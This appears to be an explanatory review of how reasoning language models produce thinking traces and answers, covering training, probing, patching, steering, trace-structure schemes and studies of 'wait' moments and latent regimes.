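# Reasoning traces in language models: what happens during thinking and how the end of thinking relates to the answer

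## How a reasoning model thinks and answers, and how its states are read

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long passage of working before it answers. The same network generates both as ordinary text, separated by a special end-of-thinking token. This token ends the thinking phase and begins the answer phase. Researchers call the text from the thinking phase the trace.

A trace looks like a record of how the model reached its answer, and safety researchers would like to use it as one. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) write in *Reasoning Theater* that if people can watch a model work, they should be able to spot malicious intentions or flawed logic and respond. Whether that works depends on how the trace relates to what the network computes while writing it, and on how much of the answer is already settled when the thinking ends.

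### The output format and the training behind it

DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a standard case. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) includes a training example based on a competition problem. For each positive integer n, S_n is the smallest possible value of the sum of √((2k−1)² + a_k²) for k from 1 to n, where the a_k are positive numbers that add up to 17. The task is to find the only n for which S_n is a whole number. The response starts with an opening tag and a chatty line about trying to solve the problem. The trace first treats the square roots as sides of triangles, then switches to calculus and reaches S_n = √(n⁴ + 289). The next line is "Wait, that seems too simplified. Let me check my steps". After the check, the trace factorises 289 and reaches n = 12, and substituting 12 into the formula gives 145, a whole number. A closing tag ends the thinking. The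 answer phase opens with "To solve the problem" and repeats the derivation in tidier form, ending with 12.

The closing tag is an ordinary token, so the model can generate it or software can insert it. In the non-thinking mode of Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba, the software supplies an empty thinking block and the model answers directly after it, as *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) describes. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) also describes a thinking budget. When the trace reaches a set length, the software inserts a sentence about limited time and a closing tag, and the model answers from what it has written so far. According to the report, the models gained this ability from training on both the thinking and non-thinking modes, without being explicitly trained for it.

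The traces come from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes the rewarded attempts more probable. DeepSeek-AI trained a first version, R1-Zero, with reinforcement learning alone. For each question the model produced 16 outputs, and an automatic checker rewarded correct final answers and, with equal weight, the use of the thinking tags. The training signal for output i is its advantage, A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation, where r_i is its reward and the mean and standard deviation are calculated over all 16 rewards. Leaving the format reward aside, if 4 outputs earn 1 and the other 12 earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. During training, accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The responses also grew longer, and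 at one stage the word "wait" suddenly became frequent.

These rewards did not constrain the content of the reasoning, so they did not require the trace to match what the network was computing. For the finished DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-AI added thousands of example traces in a conversational style, a reward for keeping the trace in one language, and a safety reward that scored the trace together with the answer.

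Many smaller reasoning models learned to think by imitation, or distillation. DeepSeek-AI fine-tuned six open models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on about 800,000 samples collected while building R1. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) cites the company's finding that models distilled this way beat small models it had trained directly with reinforcement learning. The smaller Qwen3 models first learn from a larger teacher's outputs, then generate their own and adjust their token probabilities towards the teacher's. Many of the experiments in later sections use distilled models, so a "wait" in those models' traces could be a pattern learned from the teacher.

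### What the network computes while it writes

A language model writes one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. It takes the text so far and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software picks one and appends it, and the model runs again on the longer text. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the probability of a whole text as a product of such steps:

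P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

A trace and its answer form a single sequence. The model generates the answer after the trace in the same way that it generates the trace's second sentence after the first.

The model represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the vector the output of an attention block, which brings in information from other positions, and the output of a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. The vector at one token position after one layer is called a hidden state. In the 32-layer model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), a hidden state has 4,096 numbers. After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the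 softmax function turns these scores into probabilities.

Attention is the only route by which positions exchange information. An attention head computes a query from the hidden state at the current position, and a key and a value from the state at every position up to and including it. It compares the query with each key:

weight on position j = softmax over j of (query · keyⱼ / √d)

where d is the length of the key. The head then adds up the values in proportion to these weights and writes the result into the current position's vector. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) likens each position's stream of vectors to an addressable memory that attention heads write to and read from.

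Each position in the text can attend to earlier positions but not to later ones. The hidden states at earlier positions therefore don't change as the text grows, so the software can store their keys and values instead of recomputing them for each new token. For the same reason, experimenters can collect the hidden states from a finished text by running it through the model once. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) do this in *Therefore I am. I Think*, collecting the states at every position in the thinking, from just before its first token to its last.

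### Three meanings of "the state at the end of thinking"

Researchers can mean quite different things by this phrase, and some apparent disagreements between studies come down to it.

"The state at the end of thinking" may refer to a single vector, the hidden state at the last thinking token or the end-of-thinking token, at some chosen layer. Most probes of the end of thinking read this vector. The phrase may also refer to the stored keys and values of the whole trace, which the answer phase can access. A trace of 5,000 tokens in a 32-layer model involves 160,000 hidden states, and each new answer token can draw on keys and values from all 5,000 positions at every layer. Finally, the phrase may refer to the text of the trace, which is all that a human reader or another model sees.

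For a given model and question, the text of the trace determines the stored keys and values, because feeding in the same tokens produces the same states, apart from small numerical differences. Anyone with the question, the trace and the model's weights could therefore recompute everything the stored keys and values contain. However, these include results of processing the text that the text itself may not state. For example, a state in the middle of a trace may favour option B even though no sentence has mentioned a preference.

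The single vector at the closing tag need not contain everything that the answer phase can read from the rest of the trace. At the top layer, it only has to predict the next token. In the competition problem above, the answer phase begins with the word "To" and reaches the number 12 at the end of a full derivation. By then the network has computed hundreds of new vectors, each with access to the trace. The vector at the closing tag could therefore be sufficient to predict "To" without containing any information about 12.

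Failing to read a model's answer from a single hidden-state vector is weak evidence that the model has no answer. Boppana and colleagues trained classifiers to predict which of four options DeepSeek-R1 would finally choose on MMLU-Redux, a set of exam questions across many subjects. A classifier reading the hidden state at one position was right 31.85% of the time. One that pooled the states of all positions so far reached 87.98%, while the same pooled classifier trained on random labels got 28.24%, about chance. These figures are averages over positions throughout the trace, and the single-position classifier improved a little towards the very end, so they don't establish what the last vector holds. For a simpler question, the last vector can be enough. Esakkiraja and colleagues, who trained a separate classifier for each position, predicted almost perfectly from the last thinking token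 whether a model would call an external tool such as a search function. That is a yes-or-no decision that shapes the very next thing the model writes.

### Instruments: what is present and what is used

Information is decodable from a hidden state if a classifier can recover it from that state. The model uses the information if changing it would change the output. Information can be decodable even if the model doesn't use it at all. For example, when a model works on a physics question written in French, any competent classifier could presumably identify the language from the model's hidden states, but the language may have no effect on whether the model chooses option A or D.

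The **linear probe** is the simplest instrument. It computes

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

where h is a hidden state, w is a vector of learned weights, b is a learned constant, and the sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. With a two-number state h = (2, −1), weights w = (1, 0.5) and b = −0.5, the sum is 1 and p is about 0.73. Researchers fit w and b on labelled examples and then test the probe on new ones. Its purpose, in the account of *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024), is to test whether the states encode a piece of information. A success shows presence. It leaves open whether any later computation in the model consults w or anything like it.

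An **attention probe** reads many positions at once. It learns how much weight to give each position and classifies the weighted sum of the hidden states. This suits long traces, where the informative tokens may be few and scattered, but it makes the result harder to interpret, because the probe could combine clues from 50 positions that the model itself never brings together. The random-label test of Boppana and colleagues rules out a probe that only memorises, but not this possibility. Like the linear probe, an attention probe shows only that information is present in the hidden states.

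In **forced answering**, researchers cut the trace at some point and make the model answer at once. Boppana and colleagues append the closing tag and the beginning of a formatted answer, so that the next token has to be a letter, and read off the probabilities of A to D. This goes further than a probe, because the model itself turns the partial trace into an answer. But the model gets a few more steps of computation after the cut, and may work out the answer during those steps. Interrupting the model can also make its answer worse. In distilled models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, forced answers became worse in the second half of the trace, and the authors suspect that these answers relied too heavily on whatever the model was working through at that moment. The method shows what the model would answer if stopped at a given point, but not how the uninterrupted run reaches its answer.

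In **resampling**, the researcher has the model continue from a given point many times and counts how often these continuations, called rollouts, reach each answer. If 90 of 100 rollouts end in B with a certain sentence in place and 50 of 100 do without it, the sentence matters to the outcome. This is evidence that the model uses the sentence, but it doesn't show which hidden states carry the effect. Resampling is also expensive, and Boppana and colleagues say a thorough analysis could be cost-prohibitive for models with hundreds of billions of parameters or for very long traces.

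**Activation patching** tests whether a model uses a hidden state by copying that state from one run into another. Zhang and Nanda (2023) explain the method with three runs in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. In the first, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher saves its internal activations. In the second, it completes "The Colosseum is in". In the third, it gets the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher replaces one activation with its saved counterpart. If the output is now "Paris", that component probably matters for the answer. The results also depend on how the prompt is altered. In one test on the older model GPT-2 XL, adding random noise to the prompt gave peak effects two to five times as high as swapping in a similar landmark. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping because they suspect that noise pushes the model into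 states it never normally enters. A patch that has no effect is ambiguous, because other positions may carry the same information. For example, replacing only the vector at the end-of-thinking token leaves all the stored keys and values of the trace in place.

**Steering** adds a chosen vector v, scaled by a strength α, to the hidden states h during a run: h′ = h + αv. Esakkiraja and colleagues take v to be the average state before tool calls minus the average state before other responses. On one benchmark, adding this vector with α = 12 made Qwen3-4B call a tool in 62% of the test cases where it had not done so before. A vector of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no decisions, so the size of the vector alone does not explain the effect. Steering shows that a direction can change behaviour, but it is less clear that the direction does so in an ordinary run, since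 α = 12 moves the state by twelve times the average gap between the two groups.

### Reading the scores

Studies of probes mostly report two kinds of number. AUROC measures ranking: it is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose a probe scores five answers for correctness and gives the three correct ones 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and the two wrong ones 0.6 and 0.2. There are six pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. The correct one scores higher in five of them, the exception being 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. (For plain accuracy on four-option questions, guessing gives about a quarter, which is why 31.85% above was a poor result.)

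Calibration error measures how far a probe's scores are from the fraction of answers that are correct. Suppose a probe gives ten answers a score of 0.9 and seven of them are correct, and gives another ten a score of 0.6 and six are correct. The gaps are 0.2 and 0, and their average, weighted by group size, is an expected calibration error of 0.1. Halving every score would raise this error to 0.275 without changing the AUROC.

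A probe can rank answers well and still be poorly calibrated. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes to predict whether an intermediate answer in a trace is correct. On AIME problems, with an 8-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on those same problems had an AUROC of 0.80 and a calibration error of 0.10. A probe trained on logic puzzles ranked the AIME answers just as well, with an AUROC of 0.81, but its calibration error was 0.31. Stopping a model once a probe gives its answer a 90% chance of being correct requires good calibration as well as good ranking.

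### The models under study

Probing, patching and steering require access to a network's internals, so most of this research uses open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Many of the models studied are small. Esakkiraja and colleagues work mainly with models of 4 and 9 billion parameters, and Zhang and colleagues with models of 1.5 to 70 billion. Boppana and colleagues are unusual in including the full DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion. When a developer offers a model only as a service, outsiders cannot access its hidden states and see only as much of the raw trace as the developer chooses to show. Model size may well affect the conclusions. In Boppana and colleagues' data, probes read the eventual answer more accurately at the start of the trace in the largest model than in its small distilled versions.

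### Three views of what the thinking does

One view is that the written thinking produces the answer. Each token the model writes becomes input for the next, so the model can use the trace to carry out a computation too long for a single pass through its layers. If so, changing the steps that matter should change the answer.

A rival view, which Esakkiraja and colleagues defend for tool calls, is that the model has largely made its choice before the first thinking token. If so, the trace mostly elaborates or justifies that choice, and a probe should be able to predict the choice from the model's states before thinking begins.

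Zhang and colleagues take another view, that hidden states contain knowledge the model does not use. For instance, the states may indicate that an intermediate answer is correct while the model keeps checking it for another thousand tokens.

The views are partly compatible, since a model could settle on an answer to an easy question immediately but need the reasoning trace to work out a hard one.

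## What happens during the thinking phase

Researchers who study the text of a reasoning trace mostly split it into steps and label each step by its function, such as calculating or checking. Others study the accompanying hidden states, looking for patterns that occur with particular kinds of step or last for several steps.

### Stages and episodes

Marjanović and colleagues give the coarsest description, dividing DeepSeek-R1's traces into four consecutive stages. A trace defines the problem, reaches a first solution, repeatedly checks that solution or tries another route, and then settles on an answer. Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *ReTrace*, built interactive diagrams of traces from these stages. The 18 people in their study understood a model's reasoning more accurately and with less effort from the diagrams than from the raw text. The stages therefore seem useful to readers,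 although different readers might draw the boundaries in different places. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningFlow*, list the scheme among those that no group of human annotators had cross-checked.

Li, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models*, use a finer scheme adapted from research on people. The education researcher Alan Schoenfeld studied videotapes of students and mathematicians thinking aloud over problems, and divided their work into seven types of episode. Li and colleagues use these seven and add an eighth, Answer. The solver goes over the question in Read, works out its structure in Analyze, commits to a method in Plan, and carries it out in Implement. In Explore, the solver tries ideas tentatively, using words like "maybe". In Verify, the solver judges whether a step is right, and in Monitor, the solver comments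 on how the work is going, using words like "confusing" or "messy".

GPT-5 applied these labels to 410,991 sentences that 15 models wrote while solving 100 olympiad-level maths problems. On 7,067 sentences that people had also labelled, it chose the same label 86% of the time.

To compare traces of different lengths, Li and colleagues rescaled each one to run from 0% to 100%. Reading drops off almost immediately, while analysis, planning and exploration decline more gradually. Implementation peaks in the middle. Verification rises steadily towards the end, and monitoring is most common at the start and end. For the open reasoning models, the text included the answer phase, which probably accounts for some of the late rise in Answer sentences.

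These smooth curves are averages over many traces, and a single trace can look different. A trace that alternates ten times between trying an idea and checking it still contributes to the gradual decline in exploration and rise in verification. The reconsideration cycles that Marjanović and colleagues describe could therefore occur without being visible in the curves.

The proportions also vary with the problem. Qwen3-32B in thinking mode used 11% of its tokens for verification on olympiad problems and 56% on 50 school-level word problems. DeepSeek-R1's share fell slightly, from 10% to 8%, so heavy checking on easy problems seems to depend on the model.

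### Trees and graphs

A sequence of labels doesn't record which earlier step a later one returns to. *ReJump* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds this by representing a trace as a tree and a path through it. Each node of the tree is a partial solution, and its parent is the partial solution it builds on. The path records the order in which the trace visits the nodes, and each move calculates a new step, verifies an old one, or backtracks to an old one to try something else. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracts the tree and path from the text. People who checked its extractions from DeepSeek-R1's solutions to MATH-500, a set of competition math problems, judged 81% of them correct.

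ReasoningFlow, the scheme of Lee and colleagues, works with smaller units. It can split a sentence in two if the halves serve different purposes, and it links the pieces with labelled arrows. It has eight labels for the pieces, including Planning, Reasoning and Reflection, and 14 for the arrows. An "infer" arrow runs from a premise to its result, and an "attack" arrow runs from a statement to a later one that contradicts it. People who labelled the same traces independently agreed closely. The automatic version is less reliable on arrows. Its F1 score, which falls with both missed and invented arrows, was 0.65 against graphs that people drew themselves and 0.87 against graphs that people made by correcting the automatic output.

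The table below applies all four schemes to an invented trace for the question "How many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 4 or 6?"

| Step | Text | Stage | Episode | ReJump move | ReasoningFlow label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I need the numbers up to 100 that 4 or 6 divides. | Defining the problem | Read | Start | Restatement of the question |
| 2 | I'll count each kind and add. | First solution | Plan | None | Planning |
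| 3 | There are 25 multiples of 4 and 16 of 6. | First solution | Implement | Calculate node A | Reasoning, executes 2 |
| 4 | So the total is 41. | First solution | Implement | Calculate node B | Reasoning, inferred from 3 |
| 5 | Wait, 12 is on both lists, so that counts it twice. | Reconsideration | Verify | Verify B | Reasoning, attacks 4 |
| 6 | Maybe I can subtract the overlap. | Reconsideration | Explore | Backtrack to A | Planning, backtracks from 2 |
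| 7 | There are 8 multiples of 12, and 25 + 16 − 8 = 33. | Reconsideration | Implement | Calculate node C | Reasoning, executes 6 |
| 8 | That looks right. | Reconsideration | Verify | Verify C | Reflection, positive about 7 |
| 9 | The answer is 33. | Final answer | Answer | End | Conclusion, inferred from 7 |

Zeng and colleagues calculate several measures from the tree. This trace reaches two solutions, 41 and 33, and one is correct, so its success rate is one half. The path from B to C goes up to A and down again, so the jump distance is 2. A longer jump would mean the second attempt had less in common with the first.

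### How reasoning models differ from ordinary ones

The cleanest comparison is between Qwen3-32B with and without thinking. On the olympiad problems of Li and colleagues, the model without thinking used 66% of its tokens for implementation, 1% for exploration and 3% for verification. With thinking, the shares were 37%, 12% and 11%. Responses also grew from about 2,600 tokens to 12,900, so average exploration rose from 26 tokens to about 1,500.

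The order of episodes differs too. Li and colleagues looked for short sequences whose presence best distinguishes thinking text from other text, and ranked them by mutual information:

I(X; G) = Σ p(x, g) log [ p(x, g) / (p(x) p(g)) ]

Here x records whether a sequence occurs in a text, and g records which kind of text it is. The result is zero if the sequence is equally common in both kinds. The highest-scoring sequences were loops, such as exploration followed by monitoring, or verification followed by more exploration. Ordinary responses mostly move forward to implementation. But a text of 10,000 tokens has many more chances to contain any given sequence than one of 700, so length alone may explain some of this difference. The percentages in the previous paragraph don't have that problem.

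These habits are specific to the thinking phase. Li and colleagues could see only the answer phase of OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini, where exploration made up less than 1% of the tokens, much as in ordinary models.

Zeng and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, with ordinary models from the same developers on the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. The reasoning models solved more puzzles because they made more attempts, and more varied ones, within a single trace. Their success rate per attempted solution was similar to that of the ordinary models.

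Different reasoning models also write in similar ways. Lee and colleagues counted how often each combination of two steps and the arrow between them occurs, and compared models by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. The ordinary models Qwen2.5-32B and DeepSeek-V3 differed by 0.083, but the reasoning models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 differed by only 0.010. Imitation can also transfer these patterns. In Li and colleagues' data, a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters divides its tokens among the episodes much as DeepSeek-R1 does, though it is hundreds of times smaller.

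Training a model to be brief can remove some of these patterns and leave others. One method, L1, cut that distilled model's average response from 9,897 tokens to 2,437. It also reduced the share of verification from 11% to 7% and made loops between analysis and verification much rarer. Another method, by Arora and Zanette, cut the average to 5,312 tokens but barely changed the shares.

### What separates failing from successful traces

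Li and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to 500 traces from five reasoning models, predicting whether each answer was correct from the share of the trace each type of episode took up and the transitions between episodes. Correct answers were more common when exploration led into monitoring (coefficient +0.41) or analysis (+0.31). Wrong answers were more common when exploration took up a large share of the trace (−0.54) or led straight to an answer (−0.41). The regression didn't control for problem difficulty. Hard problems probably cause both more exploration and more wrong answers, so the coefficients don't show that exploring less would help.

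Sourav and Balwani (2026), in *The Tell-Tale Trace*, control for difficulty by comparing failed and successful traces on the same satisfiability problem. Given clauses such as "A or B" and "not A or C", the model has to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies all of them. In 105 pairs, Llama3-8B failed and Qwen3-14B succeeded. The failing traces were about half as long and repeated themselves more. They started to finalise an answer earlier, on average 77% of the way through compared with 90% for the successful traces. Both mentioned about as many of the clauses, so the failures don't seem to come from overlooking parts of the problem.

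This comparison uses the same problems but different models, and Llama3-8B may simply write shorter answers than Qwen3-14B. Sourav and Balwani therefore also compared Llama3-8B with Llama3-70B. The failing traces still had more repetition and less variety in what came next, but the difference in length and the extra checking did not recur. Within a single model, the consistent sign of failure was more backtracking.

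Showing that a problem has no solution requires ruling out every possible choice of values, but Llama3-70B tended to propose one choice, check it and wrongly declare success. A prompt telling it to split the problem into cases and look for contradictions raised accuracy from 13.3% to 85.0%. This improvement could mean that the procedure in the trace matters to the answer, but the model may simply have become more reluctant to claim a solution. The prompt also told it to claim one only after a complete check, and no problem in this test had a solution, so that reluctance alone would have raised accuracy.

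Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) use logic puzzles, so that software can check individual claims such as "this cell contains a 9". They connect the claims into a graph and measure how much of the reasoning runs through a few of them. Starting from the claims that have no premises, they let a quantity flow along the arrows and record how much passes through each claim. If H is the entropy of that distribution, which is high when the flow spreads widely, the efficiency is

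η = (log |V| − H) / (log |V| − log |C*|)

where |V| is the number of claims in the trace and |C*| the smallest number that states the solution. Suppose a trace makes 100 claims and the solution needs 10. If the flow spreads evenly over all 100, H equals log 100 and η is 0. If it spreads evenly over just 10, η is 1. Traces with higher efficiency made more accurate claims and reached their first error later, but they were not reliably shorter. In longer traces, a greater part of the graph went on verification. Even so, an inefficient trace can succeed. Berdoz and colleagues show a focused and a diffuse trace by the same model on the same puzzle, and both solve it.

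Errors in a trace often have no visible effect on the answer. In the reasoning models that Lee and colleagues studied, 79.6% of the erroneous steps were not linked to the final answer, even through other steps. Another 6.0% led to a correct answer, and 14.4% led to a wrong one. Checking along the way accounts for some of this. The traces averaged 19.1 local checks, which deal with a step soon after it appears, and 6.1 checks of a complete answer. When a local check explicitly corrected a step, 64% of the original steps were valid, compared with 84% of the replacements.

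Passing remarks in a trace also give some information about whether earlier steps were correct. Steps that later received a favourable remark were correct 78.1% of the time, compared with 66.2% for steps that received an unsure remark and 45.6% for steps that received a critical one. A language model judged whether each step was correct, so the exact figures depend on that judge.

An "unused" error in this analysis is one that the written argument doesn't build on, though the network might still have used it. To test how closely the graph of a trace matches what the network used, Lee and colleagues applied *Thought Anchors*, a method by Bogdan and colleagues that hides one step from the model's attention and measures how much the probabilities of a later step's tokens change. These scores predicted the graph's arrows better than chance, but not much better than linking each step to its nearest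 neighbours. Lee and colleagues conclude that the structure of the text does not reflect the causal dependencies. The scores could also be a noisy measure of those dependencies, since they fall as steps get further apart. Either way, the graph does not reliably show which steps the network used.

### "Wait" and "aha" moments

DeepSeek-AI's account of R1-Zero made famous a step that looks like sudden insight, in which the trace breaks off with a "wait", re-evaluates its approach and moves to a better one. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested how often such shifts occur and whether they help. They trained models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters with reinforcement learning and collected more than a million traces at checkpoints during training. The tasks were maths problems, cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding cars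 out of the way on a grid.

Their procedure first searches a trace for cues such as "wait" or "actually". GPT-4o then uses a fixed rubric to classify whether the trace really changes strategy, and doubtful cases count as no shift. Its classifications agreed well with the majority human judgement (a kappa of 0.79, where 0 is chance and 1 perfect agreement). The method cannot detect a change of approach that isn't marked in the text.

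Shifts appeared in 6.3% of traces and did not become more frequent with training. For the smallest model, traces with a shift were correct 2.6% of the time and traces without one 16.4%. This gap is misleading because more than four fifths of the traces with shifts come from Rush Hour, which the model almost never solves, with or without a shift. On the maths problems alone, accuracy was 14.4% with a shift and 32.7% without. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro compared traces on the same problem, the difference shrank to about 8 percentage points. On crosswords, traces with a shift were correct more often, but the advantage was not statistically significant in the same comparison.

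Shifts on maths problems correlate with failure but may not cause it. A model may change strategy because an attempt is already going badly, and the attempt might have gone even worse without the change. Resampling the same partial traces with and without the shift could show whether shifts cause failure. Researchers could also check whether a probe's prediction of the answer changes when the shift occurs.

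d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also define a stricter "aha" moment, for a given problem and training checkpoint. All earlier checkpoints must have mostly failed on the problem and rarely shifted strategy on it, and at the current checkpoint traces with a shift must do better than traces overall. Only 1.79% of samples met these conditions. For the full DeepSeek-R1 they give two incompatible rates of ordinary shifts on the same set of maths problems, 4.96% in one comparison and at most 0.25% in another, so it is unclear how common they are in the model that started the discussion.

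These results measure something different from the 19 local checks per trace that Lee and colleagues found, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict. In the invented trace, step 5 identifies the double counting and step 6 repairs the original plan. Lee and colleagues would count that as a local correction, but a judge looking for a new strategy might well not count it. Lee and colleagues also studied much larger models. Small corrections can therefore be frequent and useful even if dramatic changes of direction are rare and mostly happen when the reasoning is going badly.

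Prompting a model to reconsider can also help. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro had the model try each problem again with an added sentence telling it to reconsider. Accuracy on maths rose from 32.2% to 40.6%, with 50,574 answers changing from wrong to right and 23,500 from right to wrong. The gain was larger where the model's token probabilities had been more spread out, a sign of uncertainty. On crosswords, the gain was under half a point. The experiment does not show whether the model's spontaneous shifts help.

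### Directions for particular behaviours

If backtracking is a distinct behaviour, something in the hidden states should differ when a model is about to do it. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, looked for such differences in three distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1. They collected traces on 500 tasks and had GPT-4o label the passages. One task is a riddle about something that has cities but no houses. The trace considers a city without residential buildings, which GPT-4o labelled as testing an example. It then continues "Wait, perhaps it refers to something that *displays* cities", and that got the label backtracking. (The answer is a map.)

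For each behaviour and layer, they calculate a difference of averages, as Esakkiraja and colleagues did for tool calls, but with the whole dataset as the comparison:

u = mean(h in backtracking passages) − mean(h overall)

If hidden states had only two numbers and averaged (3, 1) in backtracking passages and (1, 1) overall, u would be the difference, (2, 0). The averages include the token just before each passage because the model begins the behaviour there. Venhoff and colleagues then rescale u to the length of the average hidden state.

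The next step is to choose a layer. Testing every layer by activation patching would take a great many runs, so they use an approximation called attribution patching:

ΔL ≈ u · ∂L/∂h

L measures the change in the model's next-token probabilities, and the gradient ∂L/∂h gives how fast L changes with the hidden state. Multiplying this gradient by u estimates the effect of adding u without running the model again. The estimated effects were largest in the middle layers. Venhoff and colleagues avoided early layers whose vectors closely resembled those of individual tokens, because a vector there might represent a word such as "wait" rather than a behaviour.

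When the models were steered on 50 new tasks, adding the backtracking vector increased the share of backtracking in the traces, and subtracting it reduced that share. Adding or subtracting the vectors for expressing uncertainty and testing examples likewise increased or reduced those behaviors. Most vectors pointed in clearly different directions, but those for uncertainty and backtracking were moderately similar, which makes sense if a model often expresses doubt before it changes course.

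Like other steering results, this shows that the directions can change behaviour, but not that they do so in an ordinary run. The experiment also measured only the share of text with a given label. A vector that only made the word "wait" more likely could raise the backtracking score, since the model would then continue from its own "wait". Choosing later layers makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. Venhoff and colleagues add that GPT-4o sometimes mislabelled passages, and that models trained directly by reinforcement learning might behave differently from distilled ones.

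### Regimes that last for several sentences

A behaviour direction describes a moment in the trace. Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, ask whether the hidden states also fall into regimes that last longer. They take one hidden state per sentence, at its last token and at one chosen layer, and compress it to a few coordinates, z. They then fit a model in which z follows different rules at different times:

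z at the next sentence = A_s z + b_s + noise

where s is the current regime and each regime has its own A and b. A table of probabilities governs the switches between regimes. Take the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4, 2, 1. No single simple rule fits it well, but "add 1" fits the first three steps and "halve" fits the last two. The fitting procedure finds both the rules and the points where they change. The number of regimes comes from a criterion that rewards accurate prediction and penalises extra parameters.

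Harrasse and colleagues found that a few regimes predicted the next state better than a single rule did. This advantage disappeared when they shuffled the sentences, so the regimes depend on the order of the reasoning. They also report that the regimes correspond to different stages of reasoning.

The main comparison is between reasoning models and their ordinary counterparts. The table gives the average values before and after reasoning training. Persistence is the probability that the next sentence stays in the same regime. Transition structure is how far the actual switching probabilities are from being equal. The last column is calculated from the two columns before it.

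| Model pair | Transition structure | Regimes in effective use (K) | Persistence (p) | p − 1/K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.48 → 0.60 | 4.60 → 4.65 | 0.70 → 0.82 | 0.48 → 0.60 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.39 → 0.61 | 2.60 → 5.30 | 0.78 → 0.79 | 0.40 → 0.60 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.43 → 0.58 | 3.00 → 5.80 | 0.78 → 0.77 | 0.45 → 0.60 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.55 → 0.60 | 5.25 → 5.59 | 0.74 → 0.79 | 0.55 → 0.61 |

Despite the paper's title, persistence barely changes in two of the four pairs. It increases most clearly in the Llama models, where the average stay in a regime grows from about 3.3 sentences to 5.6, calculated as 1 / (1 − p), where p is the probability of staying in the same regime from one sentence to the next. Transition structure, which Harrasse and colleagues emphasise, rises in every pair, but this rise seems to add little to the other two measures. If a model that leaves its regime moves evenly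 among the others, the distance used to measure transition structure equals p − 1/K, where K is the number of regimes, and this formula is within 0.02 of all eight published values. Reasoning training made some models use more regimes and others stay in them longer, but there is no sign in the figures that it also made the order of the regimes more regular.

Harrasse and colleagues train the compression step to place neighbouring sentences close together, which could create persistence by itself. However, the difference between ordinary and reasoning models remained when they repeated the analysis using pairs of sentences that were not neighbours, and when they kept only problems that both models solved. A harder problem is that each model processed its own text. Reasoning models write longer traces with more exploration and checking, and hidden states depend on the text, so the different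 regimes may partly reflect differences in the writing.

Some of the tests that Harrasse and colleagues call causal test only the fitted description of the network. In one, they shuffle the regime labels and find that the fitted rules predict the next state less well. This shows that the rules differ from one another, but shuffling the labels doesn't change the language model. In a more direct test, they transplant the reasoning model's dynamics into the ordinary model and report better performance on hard problems. They also use the regimes to discard partial traces that look likely to fail, which beat majority voting over several answers in 11 of 12 settings, by up to 12.5 percentage points. This filter could work even if the model made no use of the regimes, because they only need to predict failure.

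Plots of hidden states in two or three dimensions can show that states late in a trace differ from early ones, and that the order of the states is predictable. They can't show what the discarded dimensions contained. Such plots can also suggest that a trace moves through several regimes and then settles into one compact region as it finishes, but a cluster at the end could reflect similar closing sentences, or how long the trace has been running, rather than a settled answer. The four measures that Harrasse and colleagues use to compare models do not test for this pattern, since each summarises switching over the whole trace.

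## The view that the written thinking produces the answer

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can carry out in sequence before it outputs a token. The hidden state after layer 10 feeds into layer 11 at the same position and at later ones, but never back into layer 9. In a 32-layer model, information can therefore pass through at most 32 layers, however long the text is, unless the model writes it out as a token. That token enters the first layer at the next position, so a result that took all 32 layers to compute can become the input to another 32. A trace of 1,000 tokens could in principle support a chain 32,000 layers long.

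*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) describes transformers as capable of vast parallel computation but only limited serial computation, unless they write a chain of thought. Tasks that need many dependent steps should therefore require one, which is the main reason to think that the trace helps produce the answer.

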